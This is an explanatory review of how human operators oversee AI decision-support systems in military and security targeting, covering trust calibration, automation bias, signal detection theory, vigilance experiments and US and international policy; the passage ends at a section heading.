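# Trust, attention, stress and accountability in human oversight of AI-supported military and security decisions

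## What the human overseer of a military or security AI system does

Armed forces and security services collect far more imagery, radar data and intercepted communications than their staff can look through. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search and sort this material and propose a response, which a person then accepts or refuses. Such software is called a *decision-support system* because it detects, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. A prominent example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which was used in the 2026 war against Iran. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists several more, including Ukraine's Delta, which pools battlefield sensor data, and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which produced targeting recommendations in Gaza. It describes most military systems of this sort as still in development. An airport scanner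 is also a decision-support system if it draws a box round a suspected weapon and leaves the screener to decide whether to open the bag.

The *operator* is the person who monitors the system or approves or rejects its output, whatever their rank. A private watching the feed from a perimeter camera is an operator, and so is a general approving a list of targets. The visible part of the job may be a single click, and how much judgment goes into it depends on what the software did beforehand and how much of that the operator can see.

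### From sensor to approval

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have a standard model for dividing up such a job, which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a course of action, and acting. A designer can automate each stage heavily, lightly or not at all, independently of the others. A military decision-support system typically automates much of the first two stages and a good part of the third, but a person still makes the final choice and gives the order to act.

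Armed forces publish little about what their operators' screens show, so this example is invented. An army is looking for mobile missile launchers in farmland.

In acquisition, for example, a drone films a valley and software picks which frames to send on. The operator sees those frames, or perhaps only a map shaded to show coverage. They can check when the drone took the frames and whether cloud hid the ground, but cannot see the frames the software discarded.

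Analysis starts with detection. When the software draws a box around what may be a long vehicle under some trees, the operator can look inside the box and judge whether it holds a vehicle. To check for vehicles that the software missed, the operator has to search the whole image by eye, which is the work the army bought the software to avoid.

During identification, which is still part of analysis, the label beside the box changes from "vehicle" to "missile launcher", with a score of 0.87. The operator can check the label by comparing the outline with reference photographs or asking for a second sensor. The score is harder to check because it comes from a statistical model and is reasonably reliable only if the scene resembles the pictures developers trained it on. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who writes on military ethics, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026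 that small changes in the input to such systems can produce substantially different outputs, Military Times reported.

When the software ranks candidates, it moves from analysing to choosing. It places the launcher fourth of sixty, based on the threat each candidate poses and how soon it may drive away. The operator sees the order and, depending on the display, may also see the weights given to these factors. Commanders or engineers may have set those weights months earlier. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said at the same hearing that if commanders have decided that some level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within a framework that people made.

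Nomination turns a candidate target into a proposed strike. The operator receives a file with coordinates, a suggested weapon, an available aircraft and an estimate of damage to nearby buildings, and can compare it with lists of protected sites, newer imagery or a lawyer's advice. The strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war shows how much such outside checks can matter. It killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated it from the rest of the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and it is not publicly known whether any AI system nominated the building. If a target file still listed it as part of the base, someone would have had to check other sources to catch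 the mistake.

Approval is the last step in the choosing stage, and the strike is the acting stage. By the time a target reaches approval, each earlier guess is treated as fact. An object first seen as a long shape under trees reaches the approver as a launcher with a grid reference. To question that identification, the approver has to go back several steps for the image while other nominations wait.

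### Approving each action, or holding a veto

In the case above, nothing happens until a person agrees, which soldiers and diplomats call having a human "in the loop". Under the main alternative, a human "on the loop", the system acts on its own unless its supervisor steps in. A weapon with the human "out of the loop" selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that these phrases are not agreed legal categories, and that real control depends on the system's design, how forces deploy it and whether the operator can intervene before an attack.

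Approval and veto are adjacent levels on the ten-level scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out alongside their four stages. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to object and then goes ahead. If an operator is too distracted or overwhelmed to respond, a mistaken strike is stopped at level five but goes ahead at level six. In defence against an incoming missile, requiring approval is more dangerous because the missile hits if approval never comes. This is the usual argument for giving air-defence crews only a veto. In practice, the two levels differ less when an operator approves everything within seconds, because such approval provides little more oversight than a veto that is never used.

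US military doctrine has begun to provide for human vetoes over actions initiated by AI. Bloomberg reporters reviewed an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision describes current practice as humans initiating actions, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

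### The vocabulary of human performance

*Trust* is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the system will help in an uncertain situation. *Reliance* is the corresponding behaviour, acting as the system's output suggests. A sentry who thinks well of a drone alarm trusts it, and also relies on it if its silence is the reason the sentry stops scanning the sky. One can occur without the other. For example, an officer with three hundred nominations in the queue may approve the next one while thinking poorly of the software that produced it.

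*Trust calibration* is how closely the operator's trust matches what the system can do in the current conditions. According to *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), soldiers with too little trust leave a capable system unused and lose time, while soldiers with too much rely on one that is limited or untested. One of the paper's examples is a convoy in which soldiers drive the lead truck and unmanned trucks follow. If the unmanned trucks handle open road well and crowds badly, a well-calibrated soldier expects little trouble on the highway and much more in a market town.

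*Automation bias* covers two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when an analyst approves a strike on a "launcher" that the image shows to be a grain trailer. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a guard overlooks a man climbing the fence because no alarm sounded. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A radar operator who stops comparing the automatic tracks with the raw returns after a quiet month is complacent even if every track so far has been right.

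The opposite fault is *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew had rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system. They add that a person with strong automation bias cannot also be averse, but a person without the bias is not necessarily averse, so the two are not simply opposite ends of one scale.

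Other terms describe the conditions under which operators work. The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in how well operators detect rare signals as a shift goes on. For example, a guard watching border cameras misses a crossing late in the shift that they would have caught at the start. *Workload* is the demand a task makes on the operator's limited mental capacity. It is high for a drone controller who follows six video feeds while answering the radio. *Situation awareness* means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An air-defence officer with situation awareness knows that an aircraft is approaching, is climbing along a commercial route and will probably pass overhead.

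The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are real threats, and it affects how likely an alert is to be correct. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 vehicles in the farm country are launchers, and the software flags 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It will flag 9 launchers and about 100 tractors and lorries. An alert is then right about one time in twelve, although the software has classified about 99 per cent of the vehicles correctly. An operator who dismisses most of the alerts may therefore have well-calibrated trust in the software.

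Last, *accountability* is the expectation of having to justify one's decision to someone who can reward or punish. An officer who knows that a review board will go through last night's approvals on Monday is accountable in this sense. Formal responsibility is different. Under the revised US targeting doctrine, commanders are responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area whether or not anyone asks them to explain a decision. They may not be asked, since the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties need not state whether AI contributed to an incident, according to Military Times.

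### What policy asks of the operator

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Both the 2012 version, *DoDD 3000.09*, and the January 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, require designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper in which officials called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level to suit every case. The directive also requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, according to the department's announcement of the 2023 version.

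The duty to allow for human judgment therefore applies to the weapon's design, so a system can satisfy it even if its operators exercise very little judgment in practice. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. On its face, this leaves out software that only ranks and recommends, unless that software counts as part of a weapon. Much of the work described above may fall outside the directive.

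On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to issue an updated directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September. Coverage of the congressional hearing later that month still cited the 2023 directive, and no new version appears to be public, though one may exist. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor with a veto could meet that standard. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary about the risks of a rapid update, and asked what would offset those risks if the new directive cut testing short or curtailed the judgment of commanders and operators. Tan (2026), in *The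 Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observed in July that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons", the subject of the directive, means.

Congress may put the phrase into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would have the department "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This would go further than the directive, which requires only that the weapon permit such judgment.

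Allied wording is similar. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, cites "appropriate human oversight" as the British standard and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" as NATO's. Two international texts also address a psychological risk. In the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, states pledge to train personnel in order to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The May 2025 draft by the UN expert group on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Kahn and colleagues quote both passages, neither of which mentions algorithm aversion. The UN wording is not yet binding. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), a conference in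 Geneva in November 2026 ended with two more years of talks on rules that may turn out to be optional.

All these rules rest on the assumption that a trained person can tell when a recommendation is wrong if they see it, have some time to consider it and will answer for the result. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," and doubted that a person supervising several systems at once could recognise a bad recommendation in time. Whether she is right is an empirical question that the wording of the rules cannot settle. Several kinds of evidence bear on it. Theory provides a standard of good performance. Laboratory experiments isolate attention, advice, stress or accountability one at a time, mostly with civilians who have little at stake. Studies of cadets, soldiers and officers test people closer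 to the job, though often on imaginary targets, while accident investigations reconstruct real decisions, but only those that ended badly. Reporters and officials describe the systems now in use, but the public record is thin; Feldstein asked the commission how far the Pentagon checks the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Trials of training, displays and procedures test whether these can help operators do better.

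## Theory: what well-calibrated trust means and how it is measured

An operator who accepts nine recommendations in ten may be doing the job well or badly, depending on how many of them should have been accepted. Judging the operator therefore requires a standard, and theorists have offered two that fit together fairly well. One is a psychological model of what trust is based on and how it goes wrong. The other is signal detection theory, a mathematical account of when an ideal observer would act on uncertain evidence.

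### What trust rests on

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on trust between people and asked how much of it applies to machines. They treated trust as an attitude, using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. They distinguished trust from reliance because circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust, as when an operator trusts the software but lacks the time to start it.

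Some people doubt that the word "trust" fits a machine, because on a stricter view trust involves a belief in the other party's goodwill, and software has none. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study of military command from the Royal United Services Institute in London, treats trust as expectations about a system's performance, with no assumption about its motives. The motives of the system's designers still matter, as Lee and See's model shows.

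The model divides the information that trust is based on into three kinds. *Performance* is what the system does, which for the launcher-hunting software in the earlier example is its record of finding launchers. *Process* is how the system works, including which sensors feed it, which pictures its developers trained it on, and how it weighs threat against the chance of escape. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the army still uses it for that. Software built to find launchers in open desert may have an excellent record there but be a poor choice for farmland.

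People also infer one kind from another. After a month of good results, they may infer that the algorithms suit the job, and if they know what the designers intended, they may infer what the results will be. Lee and See concluded from studies of trust between people that trust is stable when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. An operator who knows only that the software has been right all month has no other reason to trust it after its first bad miss. A colleague who knows that the developers trained it on summer images can attribute the miss to snow and continue to trust the software where the ground is clear.

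There is some evidence that people form these distinctions only with use. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) describes a questionnaire based on Lee and See's model and tested on consumer products. People's answers fell into only two dimensions before they had used a product, but into three afterwards, in line with the model. If soldiers are like consumers in this respect, they distinguish fewer dimensions of trust in a new system before they use it than after.

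Lee and See also distinguished three aspects of how well trust matches a system. *Calibration* is how closely the overall level of trust matches the system's capability. *Resolution* is whether trust changes as much as capability does. If fog cuts the software's accuracy from 95 per cent to 60 per cent and the operator becomes only slightly more doubtful, resolution is poor. *Specificity* is whether trust fits the particular component and moment. An officer might reasonably trust the software to detect vehicles, trust it less to identify their type, and trust it less still after a snowfall.

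Calibration alone is a weak standard. Suppose the software is right 95 per cent of the time by day and 55 per cent by night, and does half its work in each. An operator who always expects 75 per cent accuracy is perfectly calibrated on average, but trusts the software too little by day and too much by night.

Lee and See drew good calibration as a diagonal line on a chart of trust against capability. The chart needs a common scale for the two, but there is no obvious one, because trust is a feeling and capability is measured by more than one percentage.

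### Why an alert and a silence deserve different trust

Suppose a simple aid scans 1,000 objects, 20 of them hostile, and either raises an alert or stays silent for each one. It correctly classifies 95 per cent of the hostile objects and 95 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Silence | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

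Only 19 of the 68 alerts, or 28 per cent, are correct. Of the 932 silences, one is wrong. An operator who has heard that the aid is "95 per cent accurate" and acts on every alert with 95 per cent confidence will attack 49 harmless objects. Another, who distrusts the aid after repeated false alarms, may also distrust its silences and search 932 objects to find the one it missed. Both operators apply a single level of trust to the whole system, although its silences are far more reliable than its alerts.

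As with the launchers in farmland, the low base rate is the main reason so many alerts are false. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were hostile, as they might be on the first day of an offensive, the same aid would raise 230 alerts, of which 190 (83 per cent) would be correct. An operator who had learned to doubt the alerts in a quiet month would have to trust them more overnight, even though the software had not changed.

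A single accuracy figure shows none of this. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) cites earlier research that sets 70 per cent reliability as the point at which automation becomes useful. A broken aid that never raised an alert would miss every attack, yet it would be right about 980 of the 1,000 objects above. Its accuracy would be 98 per cent, higher than the working aid's.

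Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) called the response to an alert *compliance* and the response to silence *reliance*. Meyer's example was a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. A compliant pilot deals with the ice as soon as the light comes on, and a reliant pilot does other work while the light is off. Douer and Meyer wrote in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) that the two responses are somewhat independent and that different factors affect them. "Reliance" as defined earlier covers both responses, so "response to alerts" and "response to silence" are safer terms for Meyer's distinction.

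In the example, a well-calibrated operator checks each alert carefully before acting on it and turns their attention elsewhere when there is no alert. How carefully they should check, and how much attention they can safely turn elsewhere, depends on how serious the consequences of mistakes would be.

### Signal detection theory

An operator who looks at a blurred shape gets an impression of how much it resembles a launcher. Launchers give a stronger impression than tractors on average, but the two ranges overlap, so no rule sorts every case correctly. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, separates two factors that determine how well an observer performs.

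*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. An observer with a d′ of zero is guessing. An observer with a d′ of 1 who favours neither answer catches 69 per cent of real signals and raises a false alarm in 31 per cent of cases without a signal. With a d′ of 2.3, the figures are 87 and 13 per cent. The aid in the example, with rates of 95 and 5 per cent, has a d′ of about 3.3.

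The *criterion* is how strong the evidence must be before the operator acts. The theory expresses it as a likelihood ratio. With a criterion of 10, the operator acts only if a launcher is at least ten times as likely as a tractor to produce the impression the operator has. With a lower criterion, the operator hits more launchers but also more tractors. An order to "be more careful" can only move the criterion, which reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A sharper image raises sensitivity and can reduce both.

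Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the criterion that produces the best results on average:

optimal criterion = (probability of no threat ÷ probability of threat) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The harm of an error is how much worse it is to get a case wrong than to get it right. With 20 hostile objects in 1,000, the odds of no threat are 49 to 1. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, an unaided operator should act only on evidence that favours a threat by at least 49 to 1. The aid errs at the same rate on hostile and harmless objects, which corresponds to a criterion of 1. That setting is optimal only if a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, so the engineer who chose it made a judgment about the value of lives, perhaps without noticing.

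The odds of no threat are 49 to 1 before the aid responds, about 2.6 to 1 after an alert (49 false alerts for 19 true ones), and 931 to 1 after a silence. The operator should therefore use one criterion after an alert and another after a silence. The next table shows the formula's results for an operator whose own view of each object has a d′ of 2 and is independent of the aid's.

| Relative costs | Criterion after an alert | Criterion after a silence | Flagged hostile objects attacked (of 19) | Flagged harmless objects attacked (of 49) |
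|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm | 0.026 | 9.3 | 19 | 39 |
| The two cost the same | 2.6 | 931 | 13 | 3 |
| A false alarm costs 10 times as much as a miss | 26 | 9,310 | 5 | 0 |

The top row might suit a ship that expects missiles, where a false alarm wastes an interceptor on a decoy. Under the formula, its crew would fire at nearly everything the aid flags. They would also fire at about 16 harmless objects that it did not flag, for a slightly less than even chance of stopping the one missile it missed. If some of the harmless objects are airliners, the top row understates the harm of a false alarm and the policy is monstrous. The bottom row is closer to the position of an analyst nominating buildings in a town as targets. This analyst rejects about 63 of 68 alerts. A reviewer who saw only that number would probably diagnose algorithm aversion, even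 though all the operators in the table have the same eyesight and the same aid, and use the aid perfectly.

In each row, the criterion after a silence is 361 times the criterion after an alert. The consequences of errors and the base rate move both criteria together, so the ratio between them depends only on the aid's accuracy. Meyer and Kuchar measured trust by dividing the logarithm of the operator's ratio by the logarithm of the optimal ratio. A result of 1 means that the operator trusts the aid as much as its accuracy warrants, a higher result means too much trust, and a lower one means too little. This measure provides the common scale that Lee and See's chart lacks, at least for aids that give only yes-or-no outputs.

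Meyer and Kuchar also calculated how much a person and an aid can gain from each other. Their results give little reason to expect a human approver to catch most of a machine's mistakes. Two equal detectors with a d′ of 1 reach about 1.3 together. A person with a d′ of 1 supervising an aid with a d′ of 2 reaches about 2.06 with it, hardly better than the aid alone. By their approximate formula, the operator and aid in the tables above would reach about 3.6 together, against 3.3 for the aid alone.

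Those figures are upper limits, because they assume that the operator gives the aid's advice exactly the right weight. If a weak operator overrules a strong aid too often, the pair does worse than the aid would alone. The figures also assume that the operator's evidence is independent of the aid's. An operator who studies the same cloudy image as the software has much the same evidence, and so less to add, but one who opens a newer photograph or telephones somebody who has seen the building may add a good deal. The calculation covers only detection, and an approver may also have to decide, for example, whether striking a real launcher justifies the damage to the houses beside it.

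Real observers tend to shift their criteria too little. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", after the Greek letter for the criterion, and Meyer and Kuchar cite examples from factory inspection, the reading of dental X-rays and military target detection. In the experiments with aids that they reviewed, people similarly gave valid aids too little weight and useless ones too much. Adjusting too little to how good an aid is can therefore produce both distrust and over-trust, which may partly explain why different studies find opposite faults.

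### Measuring trust and reliance

Most researchers measure people's trust in a system by asking them about it. The best-known questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), an Air Force report that became a journal article in 2000. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped sort a long list of words. Another 120 people rated how closely the 96 remaining words related to trust or to distrust, and a further group compared words in pairs. The researchers used the resulting clusters of words to write 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which users now rate from 1 to 7.

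The ratings for trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues treated the two as ends of one scale. But those correlations compare ratings of words. They show that "betray" is close in meaning to distrust and far from trust, but leave open whether one person can feel both towards one machine. When Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch and rate AI interactions, the answers did not fit a single scale and separated into trust and distrust. Averaging the 12 items can therefore give an operator with mild feelings the same score as one who has great confidence in the software and great suspicion of it. A more basic problem, according to expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), is that the original study tested words, and it is unclear whether anybody tested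 the finished statements before publishing them.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested the 12-question scale in two studies of 270 people each, who read short accounts of products such as self-driving cars and medical apps. Trust scores were much higher when the product was described as performing well or acting with integrity. Together with background measures, the scores explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in whether people said they would follow the system's advice. However, nobody in either study used a system. Answering 12 questions also interrupts a task, so the researchers produced a three-question version.

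How much people say they trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, noted that designers routinely treat trust as a goal although it may not perfectly predict reliance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies. Only one deliberately exposed people to AI errors, and in that study reliance fell less than reported trust did. None of the six formally compared people's trust with the system's accuracy. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which, surprisingly, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. This evidence is limited, but it is enough to show that questionnaires cannot replace observing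 how people use a system.

One behavioural measure of trust is how often people switch to the machine's advice. The participant makes a decision, sees the advice, and may then change their mind. The method measures influence directly and is easy to run, but it doesn't show whether the influence was good. Of two people who each switch in 40 of 100 disagreements, one may have switched only when the machine was right and the other only when it was wrong. The method also provides no information about influence in cases where the participant already agreed with the machine. And it makes people form their own view first, whereas an operator in service often sees the box the machine has drawn on the screen before studying what is inside it.

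A better method is to keep two counts, one for following wrong advice and one for rejecting right advice. Neither is useful alone. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) observes of error-checking in general, a checker can catch every error by rejecting everything, unless false alarms are limited or penalised. Even together, the two counts can mislead when threats are rare. In the example above, an operator who ignores every alert and accepts every silence would follow wrong advice in 1 case of 50 and reject right advice in 19 cases of 950. Both rates are only 2 per cent, yet the operator would miss all 20 hostile objects. Researchers would see this failure only if they counted alerts and silences separately.

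Error counts also don't separate an operator's willingness to follow an aid from their ability to spot its mistakes. An operator may follow a wrong alert because they trust the aid too much, or because nothing in the image shows that the alert is wrong. Measuring the gap between the operator's criteria, meaning the cutoffs they use with and without an alert, helps to separate the two. Douer and Meyer did this with 60 students, who judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective while a red or green light showed a machine's classification. When students with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 worked with a machine whose d′ was 2.3, the best gap between their cutoffs would have been 3.9, but the actual gap was 2.0. Their joint d′ was about 2.0, so the machine would have done better without them. Students whose own d′ was 2.3 gave the weaker machine almost exactly the right weight.

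Douer and Meyer also calculated how much of the students' final choice depended on the students themselves rather than being predictable from the coloured light. For the weak students with the good machine, the ideal share was 12 per cent but the actual share was 46 per cent, so they contributed more to the decision than was good for the result. If a well-calibrated supervisor of a much better machine should contribute only 12 per cent, then better calibration can mean less of the "human judgment" called for in policy.

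Such precision requires experimental control. The experimenters knew which items were defective, set the students' sensitivity by adjusting the rectangles, and gave each student 100 trials with each machine. A targeting cell rarely learns whether the candidates it rejected were in fact targets, and no two of its cases are alike.

### Trust in plans that nobody can check beforehand

All these measures assume that a recommendation is right or wrong and that somebody eventually finds out which. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary published by the US Army War College in August, argues that this assumption fails for software that writes plans or predicts what an enemy intends. Pfaff accepts reliability as a basis for trusting a classifier, because operators can in principle verify that a vehicle is what the software called it, and engineers can retrain the model if it is not.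 Operators cannot check a plan this way beforehand, and its outcome is weak evidence of its quality, because a plan that fails may have been the best available and one that succeeds may have rested on a spurious pattern in the data.

Pfaff proposes replacing reliability with "fit", which commanders and staffs would reassess in every decision cycle. They would ask whether the people and machines together present the relevant facts accurately and intelligibly, produce plausible explanations that suit the context, and use feedback to revise those explanations in time.

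Pfaff is right about the single plan, because a commander sees what happened under the chosen plan but not what would have happened under the rejected one. A long record of plans is little help when an enemy who faced the last plan has prepared for the next. But Pfaff puts predictions in the same class as plans, and many predictions are quite easy to score. For example, a staff knows by Saturday whether a brigade crossed the river by Friday. If the software is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 events to which it gives a 70 per cent chance should happen, and a staff can check this by recording its predictions and the outcomes. Meteorologists have judged forecasts this way for decades.

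A staff officer can also check much of a plan before anyone moves, including most of its claims about fuel, distances, bridge strength and unit positions. A plan that sends tanks over a bridge too weak to carry them is wrong whatever the enemy does. Lee and See's concept of functional specificity is useful here because the officer can trust the software's route tables while doubting its assessment of the enemy general's intentions.

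Fit also runs into the difficulty it is meant to solve. Pfaff compares a good-enough system to a predator, which needs to catch only enough of what it chases to live, but counting catches still measures reliability, with a lower pass mark. Plausibility has another weakness as a test, since language models write fluent and coherent explanations whether or not these are true, and the officer's sense of what is plausible may itself need calibrating. The contrast with classifiers is also less sharp in war than in theory, because after a strike on a supposed launcher there may be nobody on the ground to say what the object was.

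Pfaff also argues, following the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. This claim is about attention, and it applies to classifiers as much as to plans. If it is true, an operator's sensitivity falls as the aid improves, and the calculations above overstate how well the two perform together because they hold sensitivity fixed.

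Even after a staff has checked the facts and scored the forecasts, a commander may have to choose between two sound plans that rest on different assumptions about what the enemy will do. The commander then has little record of performance to go on and must rely on process and purpose, which is roughly what Pfaff recommends. His commentary reports no trial in which officers who assessed fit chose better than officers who did not.

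## Experiments on attention: long watches, rare threats and false alarms

Signal detection calculations assume that an operator is equally alert at every moment. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1940s, first on people who monitored a display without automation and later on people who supervised a machine that did the monitoring. Both groups miss things that are easy to see, and researchers still disagree about why.

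### Long watches

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed echoes late in a watch. Mackworth reduced the job to watching a blank clock face with one pointer, which moved one step every second and took 100 steps to complete a circle. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to press a key. In his results, published in 1948, people on a two-hour watch missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26 in the second and 28 in the last. Most of the decline came within the first hour, so relieving watchers every two hours is too late to prevent it.

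Mackworth also looked for ways to stop the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of this research, reports that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Double jumps made up fewer than 1 in 100 of the pointer's movements. Most later experiments have used more frequent signals, in 2 to 5 per cent of events, and Grier (2003) notes that signals may be even rarer in real watches.

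Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether watchers who report fewer signals have lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. One proposed explanation for the conflict is that the criterion may shift when events come slowly and sensitivity may fall when they come fast. However, *The vigilance decrement* reports recent challenges to the evidence for lost sensitivity.

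A simpler possibility is that people stop attending. Someone who looks away or daydreams for two minutes reports neither real signals nor false ones in that time. Averaged over the watch, the gap looks much like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity, although neither has changed. Rewarding doubtful reports would help a watcher with a strict criterion, who still notices the doubtful echo, but not one who was daydreaming and missed it.

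Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, go further and argue that perfectly sustained attention is impossible. Mackworth's results don't require so strong a claim, since his watchers still caught more than 70 per cent of the signals at the end of two hours. That detection rate might be acceptable if several people watched the same screen independently, but it is poor for a lone guard.

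### Watching a machine that is usually right

Automation was supposed to relieve people of such watches, but it often leaves them watching instead for mistakes made by the software that looks for the signals.

The best-known experiment on this job is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). An earlier Navy report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes in detail what appears to be the first of its two studies. Twenty-four adults at a simple flight simulator did two tasks by hand, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks. Software did a third, watching four gauges for readings that drifted out of range. When the software detected a drift, a red light came on and it corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on,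 and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For half the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them and 9 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Across the experiment, the constant and alternating groups therefore had about the same number of faults the software missed to catch themselves.

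People with the alternating software caught about 82 per cent of its failures, compared with about 33 per cent for people with the constant software. The two groups did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the alternating group had not caught more failures by neglecting its other work. Near the end, the experimenters switched the software off for 20 minutes without fixing the gauges. The constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

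Whether the constant software caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that people stop checking a machine because it is consistent, even if it is consistently mediocre. However, that comparison involved only about a dozen people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability. The experimenters had also told all the participants that the software would monitor the gauges and that they should concentrate on the joystick and fuel, although they still had to catch whatever the software missed. Participants may therefore have neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions.

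In the second study, participants had only the gauges to monitor. Detection was very efficient, and the software's reliability made no difference. This led many researchers to believe that complacency occurs only when people have competing tasks, which would be reassuring for an analyst who only reviews a machine's output.

For a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera searched the literature from 1983 to 2015 and found 40 studies, six of them in health care, in which people could have checked an automated aid but made errors with it. The monitoring studies largely fitted the 1993 pattern. But people with a single task also followed faulty aids or took the lack of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong, typically when the task was diagnosis and checking the machine's answer took a lot of mental work. Checking a target nomination is closer to diagnosis than to glancing at a gauge, because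 it means comparing imagery, dates and lists of protected sites. Lyell and Coiera also warned that the studies reported errors in very different ways and that few compared them statistically with an unaided group.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a similar result from an experiment on prescribing software. Participants overlooked prescribing errors when the software gave no alert, and interruptions and more complex tasks did not make this worse. Correct alerts greatly reduced the number of prescribing errors. An aid can therefore improve overall results even while making users worse at catching the errors it misses.

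### Complacency or sensible sampling

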